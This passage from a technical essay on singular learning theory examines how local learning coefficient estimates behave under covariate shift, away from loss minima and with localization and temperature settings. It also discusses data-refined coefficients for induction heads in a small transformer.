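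A model with three weights shows both outcomes. It predicts y as ab·x₁ + c·x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and the true output is pure noise. An input is (1, 0) with probability π and (0, 1) otherwise. The excess loss is

K = ½ [ π a²b² + (1 − π) c² ].

The coefficient at the origin follows from two rules in Watanabe's review. When a loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, their coefficients add. When it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The functions a², b² and c² each have a coefficient of ½, so the product a²b² has ½ and the sum a²b² + c² has 1.

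| Share of (1, 0) inputs, π | Trace of the Hessian at the origin | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

Any mixture that contains both inputs gives λ = 1, whatever their proportions. If the probe lacks x₂, c has no effect on the loss and λ falls to ½. The Hessian trace, by contrast, changes whenever π does. An estimate of λ at finite temperature also varies with π. With nβ = 22 and γ = 1, the weight c adds 0.46 to the estimate at π = 0.5 but only 0.09 at π = 0.99.

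### When no weights reproduce the data

The density-ratio argument requires D to be zero or positive at every input. Without realizability, w* still has the lowest average loss over q, but another setting may do better on some inputs. Giving those inputs enough weight then makes a different setting optimal.

Suppose the data follow the rule y = x² plus noise of variance 1, and the model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx. The best value of w is the average of x³ divided by the average of x². For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 it is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, and for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 it is (15/4)/(7/3) ≈ 1.61. The best weight therefore depends on the distribution of inputs, even when the rule for the outputs stays the same.

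At the checkpoint, where the slope is 0.75, the loss on inputs between 1 and 2 is 0.86 nats above its minimum and its gradient is −2. Nearby weights have lower loss, so the volume law does not define a coefficient there.

A bounded density ratio does not prevent this. The best slope is 1.125 if 90% of the inputs come from the lower interval and 10% from the upper one, and 1.5 if the shares are equal. The ratio of the two densities stays between 0.56 and 5, the same range as for the code and prose above.

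Because this model is regular, λ is ½ at each of these optima. In a singular model, changing only the inputs can change λ as well as the position of the optimum. Suppose the slope is 0.75 + w³ instead of w. On the lower interval the best weight is w = 0, where the excess loss grows as w⁶ and λ = 1/6. On the upper interval the best weight is w = 0.95, where the excess loss grows quadratically and λ = ½, three times as large.

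Statisticians correct for the movement of the optimum by weighting each example by the density ratio. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) states that maximum likelihood, which picks the weights with the lowest training loss, no longer converges to the right answer under covariate shift, while the weighted version does. In the straight-line model, weighting the examples in the two intervals by 0.56 and 5 turns the 90:10 sample into the equal mixture and recovers the slope of 1.5. In the three-weight model, where the data are realizable, the unweighted method already finds a best prediction for either mixture.

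Unrealizable data can also invalidate the free energy formula even without distribution shift. Consider a fair coin and a model that can assign heads any probability except those between 0.4 and 0.6. The settings 0.4 and 0.6 have equal population loss but make different predictions. On a sample of a million tosses, their total losses typically differ by about 400 nats by chance, whereas log n is 13.8. The free energy then contains a term that grows as √n, far larger than λ log n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) derives the free energy and the generalization loss for situations of this kind and shows that both behave differently from the standard case.

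### Prediction error after a covariate shift

The prediction error can change even when the coefficient λ does not. The formula λ/n describes the error of a model that learns from q and then predicts new examples from q. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) is an early theoretical study of singular models whose training and test data differ. It proves an upper bound on the Bayesian generalization error "under a very general setting". Its main finding is that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the two distributions agree, matter when they differ. The paper also proposes a variant of the free energy for choosing a model under a particular shift.

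Under the conditions of the density-ratio argument, the expected error on q′ is between a and b times the error on q, because it is an average of extra losses that are never negative. For large n, it therefore lies between aλ/n and bλ/n. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but λ alone no longer determines its size.

The straight-line model shows how the lower-order terms affect the expected excess loss. Suppose the true output is now pure noise, so that w = 0 is exact. If s is the average of x² over the training inputs, the part of the free energy that grows with n is ½ log(sn), or ½ log n + ½ log s. When the next example comes from the same distribution, the constant ½ log s cancels in F_{n+1} − F_n, and the expected excess loss is 1/(2n). When its input x comes from another distribution, ½ log(sn) becomes ½ log(sn + x²), and the average increase is s′/(2sn), where s′ is the average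 of x² over the new inputs.

When the model is trained on the 90:10 mixture of intervals and tested on the equal mixture, s is 0.53 and s′ is 1.33. The excess loss is 1.25/n instead of 0.5/n, which is within the upper bound of 2.5/n. Both distributions have λ = ½, so the 2.5-fold increase comes entirely from a constant that the usual formula drops.

Yamazaki and Watanabe followed the theorem with experiments in *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (2007). They report that the results support the theory, and that the choice of basis function, the building block of the model's predictions, is also important in some cases. In a 2024 review, Watanabe mentions further extensions of the generalization error to covariate shift and causal inference, and describes the matching information criteria as still in development. This work measures how well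 a posterior trained on q predicts examples from q′, whereas the LLC on a shifted probe measures the geometry of the q′ loss surface around one checkpoint.

### Where pretraining departs from the assumptions

In the theory, q alone determines w*. A checkpoint also depends on the training sample, and after many passes over a small dataset it is at a minimum of L_n, not of L. In the one-weight model with a million examples and β = 1/log n, a checkpoint at the minimum of its training loss gets an estimate of 0.500 on the training sample and an average of 0.428 on a held-out sample of the same size. The two estimates differ at this sample size, but both approach ½ as n grows.

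Real text is not a set of independent examples. Passages from one document share a subject and an author, and near-duplicates made up more than a third of the Pile. It is also unclear what counts as one example. If it is a document of 1,000 tokens instead of a single token, n is a thousand times smaller. The LLC doesn't change, because measuring the loss per document only multiplies K by a constant. For the Pile, the log n in the free energy would be 26.5 for tokens and 19.6 for documents, and λ/n would differ by a factor of a thousand.

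The theory also makes an assumption about the order of the data, but a weaker one than independence. Watanabe points out that exchangeable data, whose probability is the same in any order, behave as if a distribution q were first picked at random and every example then drawn independently from it, so the results hold for that q. Random shuffling is consistent with this description, but a schedule that puts simple text first and code last is not, and a single λ cannot describe such a run (a later section covers changing mixtures).

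Gradient descent produces one setting of the weights, whereas the error formula λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. In regular models the distinction disappears for large n. In singular models Watanabe finds that maximum likelihood has a larger generalization loss than Bayesian prediction, so a researcher cannot calculate a checkpoint's held-out excess loss from its LLC. *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network* (Nagayasu, 2023) cites studies that relate stochastic gradient descent to Langevin dynamics, which samples from a posterior. This gives some reason to expect similar behaviour, but the transformers of Carroll and colleagues that never left ridge regression are evidence against treating the two as equivalent. The error formulas do not carry over to gradient descent, but the definition of λ as a volume exponent still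 holds because it does not depend on how training found the minimum.

The theorems also describe a fixed model in the limit of infinite data. Watanabe notes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. The Pile, for example, contains about 28 tokens for each weight of the largest Pythia model. As the sample size n grows, the trade-off between loss and λ log n that Carroll and colleagues used can make the posterior jump from one neighbourhood of weight space to another. Watanabe warns that these jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

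## Learning coefficient estimates when the checkpoint is not a minimum of the probe loss

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but few checkpoints are at a minimum of the probe loss. The estimator still returns a number, which has an exact formula if the probe loss is quadratic around the checkpoint.

### The estimate on a slope

Let u = w − w* be the displacement from the checkpoint, and let the probe loss be

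L(w) = L(w*) + g·u + ½ uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient at the checkpoint and H is the Hessian, which has only positive eigenvalues. The minimum lies at u = −H⁻¹g. The loss there is lower than at the checkpoint by

e = L(w*) − min L = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g,

the excess loss of the checkpoint. Without localization, the estimator draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). This is a Gaussian distribution with covariance (nβH)⁻¹, and its centre is the minimum, not the checkpoint. With d weights, the samples lie on average ½ tr(H(nβH)⁻¹) = d/(2nβ) above the minimum, and therefore d/(2nβ) − e above the checkpoint. Multiplying by nβ gives

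λ̂ = d/2 − nβ [ L(w*) − min L ].

With d = 10 and nβ = 1000, the estimate at the minimum is 5, which is the true LLC. If the checkpoint's loss is 0.002 above the minimum, the estimate falls to 3, and if it is 0.01 above, the estimate falls to −5. The LLC is a volume exponent and cannot be negative, so −5 is clearly wrong. The estimate of 3 is more misleading because a mildly degenerate minimum could have that LLC.

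The error in the estimate is proportional to nβ. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 22, at which an excess loss of 0.001 lowers the estimate by about 0.02. With the recommended β = 1/log n and a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, and the same excess loss lowers the estimate by about 72.

Shifted probes can have much larger excess losses. The straight-line model fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 has an excess loss of 0.86 on inputs between 1 and 2. With nβ = 22, the learning coefficient estimate on the shifted inputs is about −18.4, although λ is ½ at the minimum for either set of inputs.

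### What localization changes

Now add the localization term, which pulls the samples towards the checkpoint with strength γ. In one direction with gradient g and curvature h, the samples have an average displacement of −nβg/(nβh + γ) and a variance of 1/(nβh + γ). Putting these into the quadratic loss gives

λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ) − (nβ)² g² (nβh + 2γ) / [ 2(nβh + γ)² ].

Write ρ = γ/(nβh + γ) for the share of the restoring force that comes from localization. Since e = g²/(2h), the formula becomes

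λ̂ = ½(1 − ρ) − nβe(1 − ρ²).

Localization shrinks both terms, but it shrinks the curvature term by a larger factor, so in a single direction it can never turn a negative estimate positive. Without localization, the estimate is positive as long as nβe is below ½, and this threshold falls to ¼ under very strong localization.

When there are many directions, the result depends on which of them the loss slopes along. The table continues the example with d = 10 and nβ = 1000. In the first three rows, the curvature is 1 in every direction. In the last row, one direction has a curvature of 0.001 and accounts for all the excess loss.

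| Checkpoint | γ = 0 | γ = 100 | γ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the minimum | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Excess loss 0.002 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Excess loss 0.01 | −5 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
| Excess loss 0.02 along one nearly flat direction | −15 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the minimum is 6.3 units from the checkpoint, and a moderate pull keeps the sampler from reaching it. In the third row, the minimum is only 0.14 units away, so the sampler reaches it despite the pull. Localization thus protects an estimate against distant minima along gentle slopes, but not against nearby ones.

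Directions of negative curvature can make the estimate negative even where the gradient is zero, as at a saddle point. With nβ = 10, γ = 300 and h = −5, such a direction contributes −0.1. If nβh is below −γ, the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak to hold the sampler, which then moves downhill until it reaches a region where the loss surface has a different shape.

### Training and held-out samples of a regular model

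Suppose a regular, realizable model has reached the minimum of its loss on n training examples. The gradient on those examples is zero, so the learning coefficient estimate without localization is d/2 at any temperature.

A held-out sample of n other examples has its minimum elsewhere. For large n, both minima scatter independently around the true weights with covariance (nH)⁻¹, so their difference has covariance 2(nH)⁻¹. The average excess loss of the checkpoint on the held-out sample is half the trace of H times this matrix, which is d/n. The expected estimate is

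λ̂ = d/2 − nβ · d/n = d(½ − β).

With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the estimate is 14% too low, as it was for the one-weight model. At β = 1, it is −d/2. Both estimates are for the same weights and distribution, and the sampler works correctly in both cases.

A larger held-out probe increases the shortfall when β follows the recommended formula. With n training examples and m held-out ones, the estimate is d/2 − (βd/2)(1 + m/n), because mβ grows with the probe while the checkpoint stays equally far from the true weights. For a million training examples and ten million held-out ones, the estimate is only 0.16d.

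If the researcher fixes nβ at 22 instead, the shortfall with a million examples in each sample is 22d/1,000,000, less than 0.01% of the estimate. At common settings, the training and held-out estimates for a regular model near its training-loss minimum are therefore almost the same. A larger gap indicates that the checkpoint is further from the held-out minimum than ordinary sampling error would explain.

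### Sampling on one dataset and evaluating on another

The probe set guides the sampler and supplies the losses to average. Software can use different data for these two jobs, so a researcher who wants "the LLC on code" can either sample and evaluate on code, or sample on the training data and record the loss on code along the way.

Suppose the checkpoint minimizes the training loss, with Hessian H_train. Samples driven by the training data centre on the checkpoint and have covariance (nβH_train)⁻¹. Their average displacement is zero, so the slope of the probe loss cancels and only its curvature H_probe matters:

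λ̂ = ½ tr(H_probe H_train⁻¹).

This quantity cannot be negative when H_probe has no negative eigenvalues, however far the checkpoint is from the probe's minimum. It measures how much the probe loss varies among weights that are almost equally good on the training data, so it is not the LLC on the probe. The data-refined LLC of Wang and colleagues uses the probe both to determine which weights to compare and to measure how the loss varies among them.

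The two estimates can differ widely in the three-weight model, where the weight c affects only inputs of one kind. If those inputs make up 1% of the training mixture and half of the probe, the curvature in c is 0.01 on the training data and 0.5 on the probe. Then c contributes ½ · 0.5/0.01 = 25 if we sample on the training data and evaluate on the probe, but only ½ if we sample on the probe.

If the training distribution is a mixture of sources, H_train is the average of the sources' Hessians, weighted by their shares. When weighted by the same shares, the training-sampled estimates ½ tr(H_source H_train⁻¹) sum to exactly d/2, so they divide the training estimate among the sources. If each source's estimate is instead sampled on that source alone, the weighted sum need not equal the training estimate.

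For the regular model with n training and n held-out examples, the four combinations give:

| Sampling data | Evaluation data | Estimate | Per weight, β = 1/log n, n = 1 million | Per weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | d/2 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Held-out | Held-out | d(½ − β) | 0.428 | −0.5 |
| Training | Held-out | d/2 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Held-out | Training | d(½ + β) | 0.572 | 1.5 |

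In the last row, the sampler centres on the held-out minimum, where the training loss is higher than at the checkpoint, so the error has the opposite sign. If a paper reports "the LLC on held-out data" without specifying the sampling data, the estimate could correspond to either the second row or the third.

The data used for the baseline L_n(w*) can also differ. Lau and colleagues compute it on the full probe set, while the sampler's losses come from minibatches. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses the loss on the first minibatch. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents and a minibatch holds 100 of them, that baseline has a standard error of 0.05. Multiplying by nβ = 22 gives an error of 1.1 in the estimate. As with loss curves, reusing the same minibatches at every checkpoint removes much of this noise from comparisons between checkpoints,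 but not from the individual estimates.

### Modes and the effective distribution

Although language-model checkpoints are rarely minima, published estimates are usually positive and vary smoothly over training. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that the procedure measures the LLC of a different loss function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proposes a candidate for this function.

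The method starts from the probabilities q(y | x) that a continuation y follows a context x. It arranges these in a matrix with a column for each context, weights the contexts by how often they occur, and applies a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, each of which links a group of contexts to a group of continuations and has a strength called its singular value. When Chen and Murfet applied a version without the frequency weighting to the Pile, one strong mode linked "in response" and "in order" to the next token "to". Another linked openings such as "(ii" to a closing bracket.

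Rare patterns tend to have small singular values. If one continuation always follows a context and never appears after anything else, the pair forms its own mode, and its singular value is the square root of the context's probability. This is 0.01 for a context that occurs once in 10,000 and 0.001 for one that occurs once in a million.

The effective distribution is the probability distribution closest to q among those that can be expressed using only the modes above a chosen cutoff. Chen and Murfet argue that a network which has not yet learned the weak modes has little gradient towards them, either because it lacks the capacity or because it must learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. The sampler follows the same gradients, so the weak modes hardly affect its path. A checkpoint could then be a minimum of the effective loss, which covers only the patterns the model has learned, while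 the full loss still has a nonzero gradient.

Their theorem compares the LLC estimate under q with the estimate under the effective distribution. It assumes that the following conditions hold throughout a region containing every sampled point:

- the gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A;
- the losses themselves differ by less than B;
- the gradient of the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the loss by at most Q;
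- nβM is less than γ, and the step size is small enough;
- the model's probability for every continuation stays above some fixed positive number.

The probe set and the minibatches must also be large enough. With a constant step size, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

(nβ)² QA / (γ − nβM) + 2nβB.

The proof runs two samplers from the checkpoint with identical noise, one on each distribution. At every step, the difference in gradients pushes them apart by an amount proportional to A. Because nβM is less than γ, the localization pull brings them together faster than the curvature of the loss separates them, so their distance never exceeds nβA/(γ − nβM). Multiplying this bound by Q bounds the resulting difference in loss, and multiplying again by nβ bounds the resulting difference between the estimates. The term with B accounts for the remaining difference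 between the two loss functions at the same weights.

### Testing the explanation

Chen and Murfet check the theorem's conditions against the settings they used for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights (nβ = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps). With these settings, the theorem requires M, which can be any upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, to be below 30. They found no measurements of this eigenvalue for large transformers, but an image classifier with 270,000 weights had an eigenvalue of about 150, five times the limit. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120. They set Q to 10 because gradient norms stayed below 10, apart from rare spikes, in training runs of language models with 7 and 70 billion weights.

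If M is 20 and Q is 10, the bound becomes 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would guarantee agreement to within 1. It is unknown whether the weak modes of real text satisfy such limits. Chen and Murfet give a plausibility argument for B, but it treats every discarded mode as an exclusive pair of the kind described above and needs contexts longer than about 33 tokens. They also concede that the theorem requires large minibatches, whereas SGLD is meant to use small ones. They computed modes from the Pile but did not test whether removing weak modes leaves an LLC estimate unchanged.

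The assumptions also limit which checkpoints the explanation can cover. If a checkpoint is exactly a minimum of the effective loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there, so the first condition makes the gradient of the actual probe loss smaller than A. The theorem can therefore explain a reasonable estimate where the full gradient is already small, for instance on a plateau between two stages of learning, but not where the loss is falling steeply. A researcher can check which case applies by averaging the gradient over a large probe set, since sampling noise inflates the norm of a minibatch gradient.

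A bigger difficulty is that the theorem applies only where the estimator is no longer close to the LLC. The requirement nβM < γ means that localization outweighs the curvature of the loss in every direction. By the formula for a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than ¼ instead of ½. With the Pythia settings, a direction with curvature h contributes h/(2h + 60), which lies between h/120 and h/60 for curvatures between 0 and 30. At a quadratic minimum, the total therefore equals the trace of the Hessian divided by 60, to within a factor of two. The theorem shows that weak modes barely affect this total, but the total mostly measures curvature.

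Real loss surfaces are not quadratic, and other studies use other settings. In the regression transformers of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC rose while the curvature fell, so those estimates cannot have been a rescaled Hessian trace. Either the theorem's guarantee does not cover them, or their behaviour comes from higher-order terms that the quadratic formula omits.

Localization alone explains more simply why estimates seldom turn strongly negative. It keeps the sampler near its starting point, so the sampler never reaches the lower loss nearby. In a quadratic loss with no negative curvature, the slope can lower the estimate by at most (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a gradient of norm 1 lowers it by at most 0.33. Short chains reduce the effect further. Chen and Murfet used step sizes of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. In a direction where the loss has almost no curvature, 100 steps of the smaller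 size move the average displacement only 14% of the way to its final value, and 100 steps of the larger size move it 78%.

The explanations based on localization and on modes can both be true, but the estimate means something different under each. If weak modes explain the stability, the estimate describes the patterns the model has learned. If localization explains it, the estimate describes the full loss close to the checkpoint, and a positive value is not evidence that the checkpoint is a minimum of any loss.

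### Inverse temperature as resolution

The bound on the difference between the two estimates grows with β. If β rises, A and B must shrink to keep the bound constant, so the cutoff must move to include weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature β works as a resolution setting. A low β gives an estimate for a coarse version of the data, and a higher β includes rarer patterns.

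The weight c of the three-weight model shows this without any theorem. When only 1% of inputs involve c, its curvature is 0.01. With γ = 1, it contributes

| nβ | Contribution of c to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.09 |
| 220 | 0.34 |
| 2,200 | 0.48 |

The true contribution of c is ½ at every setting. At low nβ the estimator treats c as an unused weight because the samples spread widely in that direction without raising the average loss much. Lowering β therefore has much the same effect as making these inputs rarer in the probe, which also lowers the estimated contribution of c without changing λ.

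Furman and Lau describe the same dependence in physical terms. If the loss is an energy and 1/(nβ) a temperature, the LLC is the specific heat at low temperature. An estimate at a moderate temperature is then a property of the loss surface at that temperature. A material's specific heat also varies with temperature, so a single measurement need not give the low-temperature limit.

Away from a minimum, higher resolution increases the penalty from the slope. This penalty, nβe, grows in proportion to nβ, while each direction contributes at most ½. Raising nβ from 22 to 2,200 recovers most of the contribution of c, but it also raises the penalty for an excess loss of 0.01 from 0.22 to 22. For a checkpoint in the middle of training, there may be no setting that both captures rare patterns and keeps the slope's penalty negligible.

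Asymptotic theory also doesn't settle which value of nβ to use. Watanabe's theorem makes the estimator unbiased for large n when β is any constant divided by log n, so nβ must grow almost as fast as n. The theorem therefore doesn't cover holding nβ at 10 or 22 for every probe size. As Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge, it also doesn't cover the Gaussian localization term, because it requires the weights to lie in a bounded region. Lau and colleagues prove a matching expansion for the localized version, but it is only a conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

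Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that researchers had hardly studied the effect of β on transformers beyond choosing a workable value. Repeating an estimate at several values of β would show how much it depends on that choice.

### How researchers handle negative estimates

Lau and colleagues give two causes for negative estimates. The checkpoint may not be near a minimum, or the sampler may move from a minimum into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps or shorter chains, though these can leave the neighbourhood unexplored, or a larger γ, though this can outweigh the loss. In severe cases they recommend a γ of 1 to 10 with smaller steps, and a longer chain so that the loss still has time to level off. The γ of 300 in the Pythia experiments is far above that range.

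These remedies suit the second cause better than the first. When the checkpoint is on a slope, a chain that levels off has reached the lower loss, so its estimate is correctly negative. A shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint makes the slope harder to detect, but the result is still not an LLC.

For an image classifier with 18 layers, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each set of training runs and used the same settings at every checkpoint. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and report that these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. But dropping negative values while keeping positive ones raises the average, especially if the negative values cluster in one period of training, when the checkpoints are likely to be furthest from a minimum. Publishing the number of discarded estimates at each checkpoint would help readers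 judge the size of this effect.

A better sampler addresses a different problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, starting each chain at an exact minimum with a known LLC. Plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged, and it consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima. A version that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as the RMSProp optimizer does, worked over a wider range of step sizes. When the step was too large, it returned invalid numbers instead of plausible wrong ones. On attention heads of a four-layer transformer, it gave more consistent curves over training than SGLD, but the true LLC of those checkpoints is unknown. The linear-network tests included no checkpoints away from a minimum.

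Existing convergence theorems do not explain why local sampling works, even at exact minima. Many of them assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with two or more layers breaks that assumption. They leave the explanation as an open problem.

Two other approaches address the slope. One restricts the sampler to directions orthogonal to the gradient, which removes the linear term from the loss. The other, suggested by the physical analogy of Furman and Lau, measures the specific heat, which is the change in average loss per unit change in temperature and does not involve the loss at the checkpoint. In the example with d = 10 and an excess loss of 0.01, the average sampled loss is 0.005 above the minimum at nβ = 1000 and 0.010 above it at nβ = 500. The temperatures 1/(nβ) differ by 0.001, so the specific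 heat is 5, the correct LLC, whereas the ordinary estimator gives −5. However, this is the LLC at the minimum that the sampler drifted to, and in a network that is still learning, the model at that point may already have abilities that the checkpoint lacks.

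## Learning coefficients computed on deliberately chosen data

Researchers sometimes deliberately choose a shifted probe to learn which kinds of text a part of the network is used for. Wang and colleagues designed the data-refined LLC for this. Researchers can compute it for the whole network or a single component.

### The definition and the estimator

Split the weights of the checkpoint into v*, which belong to the chosen component V, and u*, which are all the others. Hold u* fixed, and let vol(t) be the volume of settings v near v* whose loss on the chosen distribution q′ differs from the loss at v* by less than t. The refined coefficient is

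λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ] as t → 0.

This is the same volume exponent as before, and it again requires a neighbourhood of v* in which no setting has a lower loss on q′ than v*.

Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by running the sampler only on the component's weights and drawing every batch from q′. They use nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains of 200 steps.

Wang and colleagues applied the estimator to all the weights of their small transformer. Encyclopedia text, simple stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages all gave the same curve over training, shifted up or down. Only programming languages gave a different shape. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest estimates, followed by computer science, physics and economics. The dip that marks the third stage of training flattened out on some probes and appeared up to 1,000 steps earlier on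 others. They suspect that these changes to the dip came from their nβ, which was higher than in the original study of the stages, and not from the data. They changed the probe and nβ together, so the curves don't show which was responsible.

### Two induction heads on code

The more detailed experiment concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position in a transformer. The model has two layers of eight heads. Wang and colleagues classified heads 6 and 7 in the second layer as induction heads, and eleven other heads as multigram heads, which complete common sequences of three or four tokens.

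Code repeats variable names and syntax, so it contains many induction patterns, while many of the multigrams in English prose are rare in it. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the estimated learning coefficient on GitHub code would rise for an induction head and fall for a head specialized to multigrams that are uncommon there. Both predictions held. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on the full mixture, but head 6 had a clearly higher estimate than head 7 on code.

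This suggested that head 6 was specialized to patterns common in code, which Wang and colleagues checked by ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and collected the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 training samples, whose loss rose most. The tokens that depended on head 6 more often involved punctuation and special characters. This check is independent of the code probe because it uses no learning coefficient and draws its samples from the ordinary training data. But it relies on examples, and a more direct test would compare the rise in loss on code and on prose when each head is removed.

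With the code probe, the estimate for head 6 peaked several thousand steps after the estimate for head 7. Wang and colleagues compared these peaks with the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. The score dropped at the time of head 6's peak when head 7 was ablated, and at the time of head 7's peak when head 6 was ablated.

Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random seeds. Only one developed two induction heads, so the separation on code could appear in at most one of them.

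### What a higher estimate on code could mean

The estimator measures how much the loss on a distribution rises when the sampler perturbs the component's weights. Wang and colleagues interpret this sensitivity in two ways. On the full mixture, they treat it as complexity, because multigram heads with higher estimates had memorized more distinct sequences, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low estimates. Hoogland also says in an interview that the coefficient is higher when a model has memorized more (Filan, 2024, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*). On code, Wang and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign that the head is more important for predicting code.

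Wang and colleagues describe the coefficient on q′ as the information that a component holds about the training patterns that occur in q′. Information about some of the patterns should not exceed information about all of them, yet the estimates for the induction heads rose on code. The density-ratio argument also implies that, if the data are realizable, restricting a mixture to one source can lower the true coefficient but never raise it. Natural text is not realizable by a model with 3 million weights, so the true coefficient may have risen. The estimates could also have risen because they were computed at a finite temperature.

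As a made-up example, suppose the loss is quadratic and each induction head has one important direction, whose curvature h is proportional to the frequency of the patterns the head handles. At these settings, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · 30h/(30h + 200) to the estimated learning coefficient. Both kinds of pattern are equally common in the mixture and more common in code, but the syntactic ones that head 6 handles increase more.

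| | Curvature, mixture | Estimate, mixture | Curvature, code | Estimate, code | True contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 7 | 6 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Head 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 24 | 0.39 | 0.5 |

The estimates reproduce the whole pattern. They are nearly equal on the mixture and rise for both heads on code, more so for head 6, even though the true coefficients never change. The inference that head 6 matters more for code is still correct in this example, but it depends on how often code uses the head, not on the volume exponent.

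The lower entropy of code is another possible cause. For a token with two possible values, the curvature of the loss in the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Code is often easy to predict, which tends to lower the estimate. Its lower entropy is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise for the induction heads, but it could explain part of the fall for the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues attribute that fall to the rarity of the multigram heads' sequences in code.

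A difference in loss level alone cannot explain the results. Irreducible noise in the text adds the same amount to the loss at every setting of the weights, so it cancels when the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint.

The gradient at the checkpoint does not cancel. By the earlier bound for a quadratic loss, it can lower the estimate by up to 4.5‖g‖² at these settings, where g is the gradient of the code loss with respect to the head's own weights. Because it can only lower the estimate, it does not explain the rise on code. It could explain the separation if it were larger for head 7, since a norm of 0.5 could lower that head's estimate by as much as 1.1. Anyone with the checkpoint could measure both gradients on a large sample of code.

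The true LLC is not known for any transformer, so Wang and colleagues claim only that the ranking of their estimates is reliable. This supports comparing head 6 with head 7 on code, where both heads share a probe and its entropy, but not comparing one head's estimate on code with its estimate on the mixture, because the errors may differ between the two probes. Wang and colleagues also report that the final estimates on the mixture rank the heads in nearly the same order as resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. Ablation usually takes less computation, so the coefficient adds little for ranking heads at a single checkpoint. Its advantage is the curve over training, which Wang and colleagues say many of their results depend on. The entropy of a fixed probe is the same at every checkpoint, so it also cannot easily explain when a curve peaks.

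Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have shaped head 6, but the head's sensitivity to code does not show that it did. Testing this requires retraining on different data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same architecture. When they gave the strongest induction tokens zero weight in the training loss, induction heads almost entirely failed to form in four models. Weighting those tokens two or four times as heavily made the heads form sooner.

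### A one-layer model as the probe

A probe distribution can come from a model instead of human-written text. Wang and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the correct answers. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the one-layer model's next-token probabilities to those of the two-layer model. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams but nothing that requires two layers to work together, so the probe should pick out the weights used for simple multigrams.

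The estimates on this probe resembled those on the full mixture until the third stage of training, when they fell below them. During that stage, the probe estimates began to decrease for the multigram heads in the first layer but kept increasing for heads in the second. Wang and colleagues inferred that the first-layer heads were giving up simple multigrams to support the second layer on harder ones.

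The slope of the probe loss is a serious alternative explanation here. The two-layer model trains on real text, so its predictions move away from the one-layer model's as it learns what that model cannot. The checkpoint is then no longer at a minimum of the probe loss, and the growing gradient would lower the estimates even if no head lost anything.

The stronger evidence for the inference comes from later ablations. At step 8,500, one first-layer head mainly completed words such as "transient" and "transactions". By the end of training, it mostly affected closing brackets and quotation marks. The prediction of "ago" after phrases such as "one year" moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer head. Wang and colleagues also removed the first-layer multigram heads' influence on one bracket-matching head in the second layer. On sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss from about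 the point in training where they expected the change of role. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. They used the coefficient to decide where to look and relied on the other methods to establish what the heads did.

### Two algorithms for checking brackets

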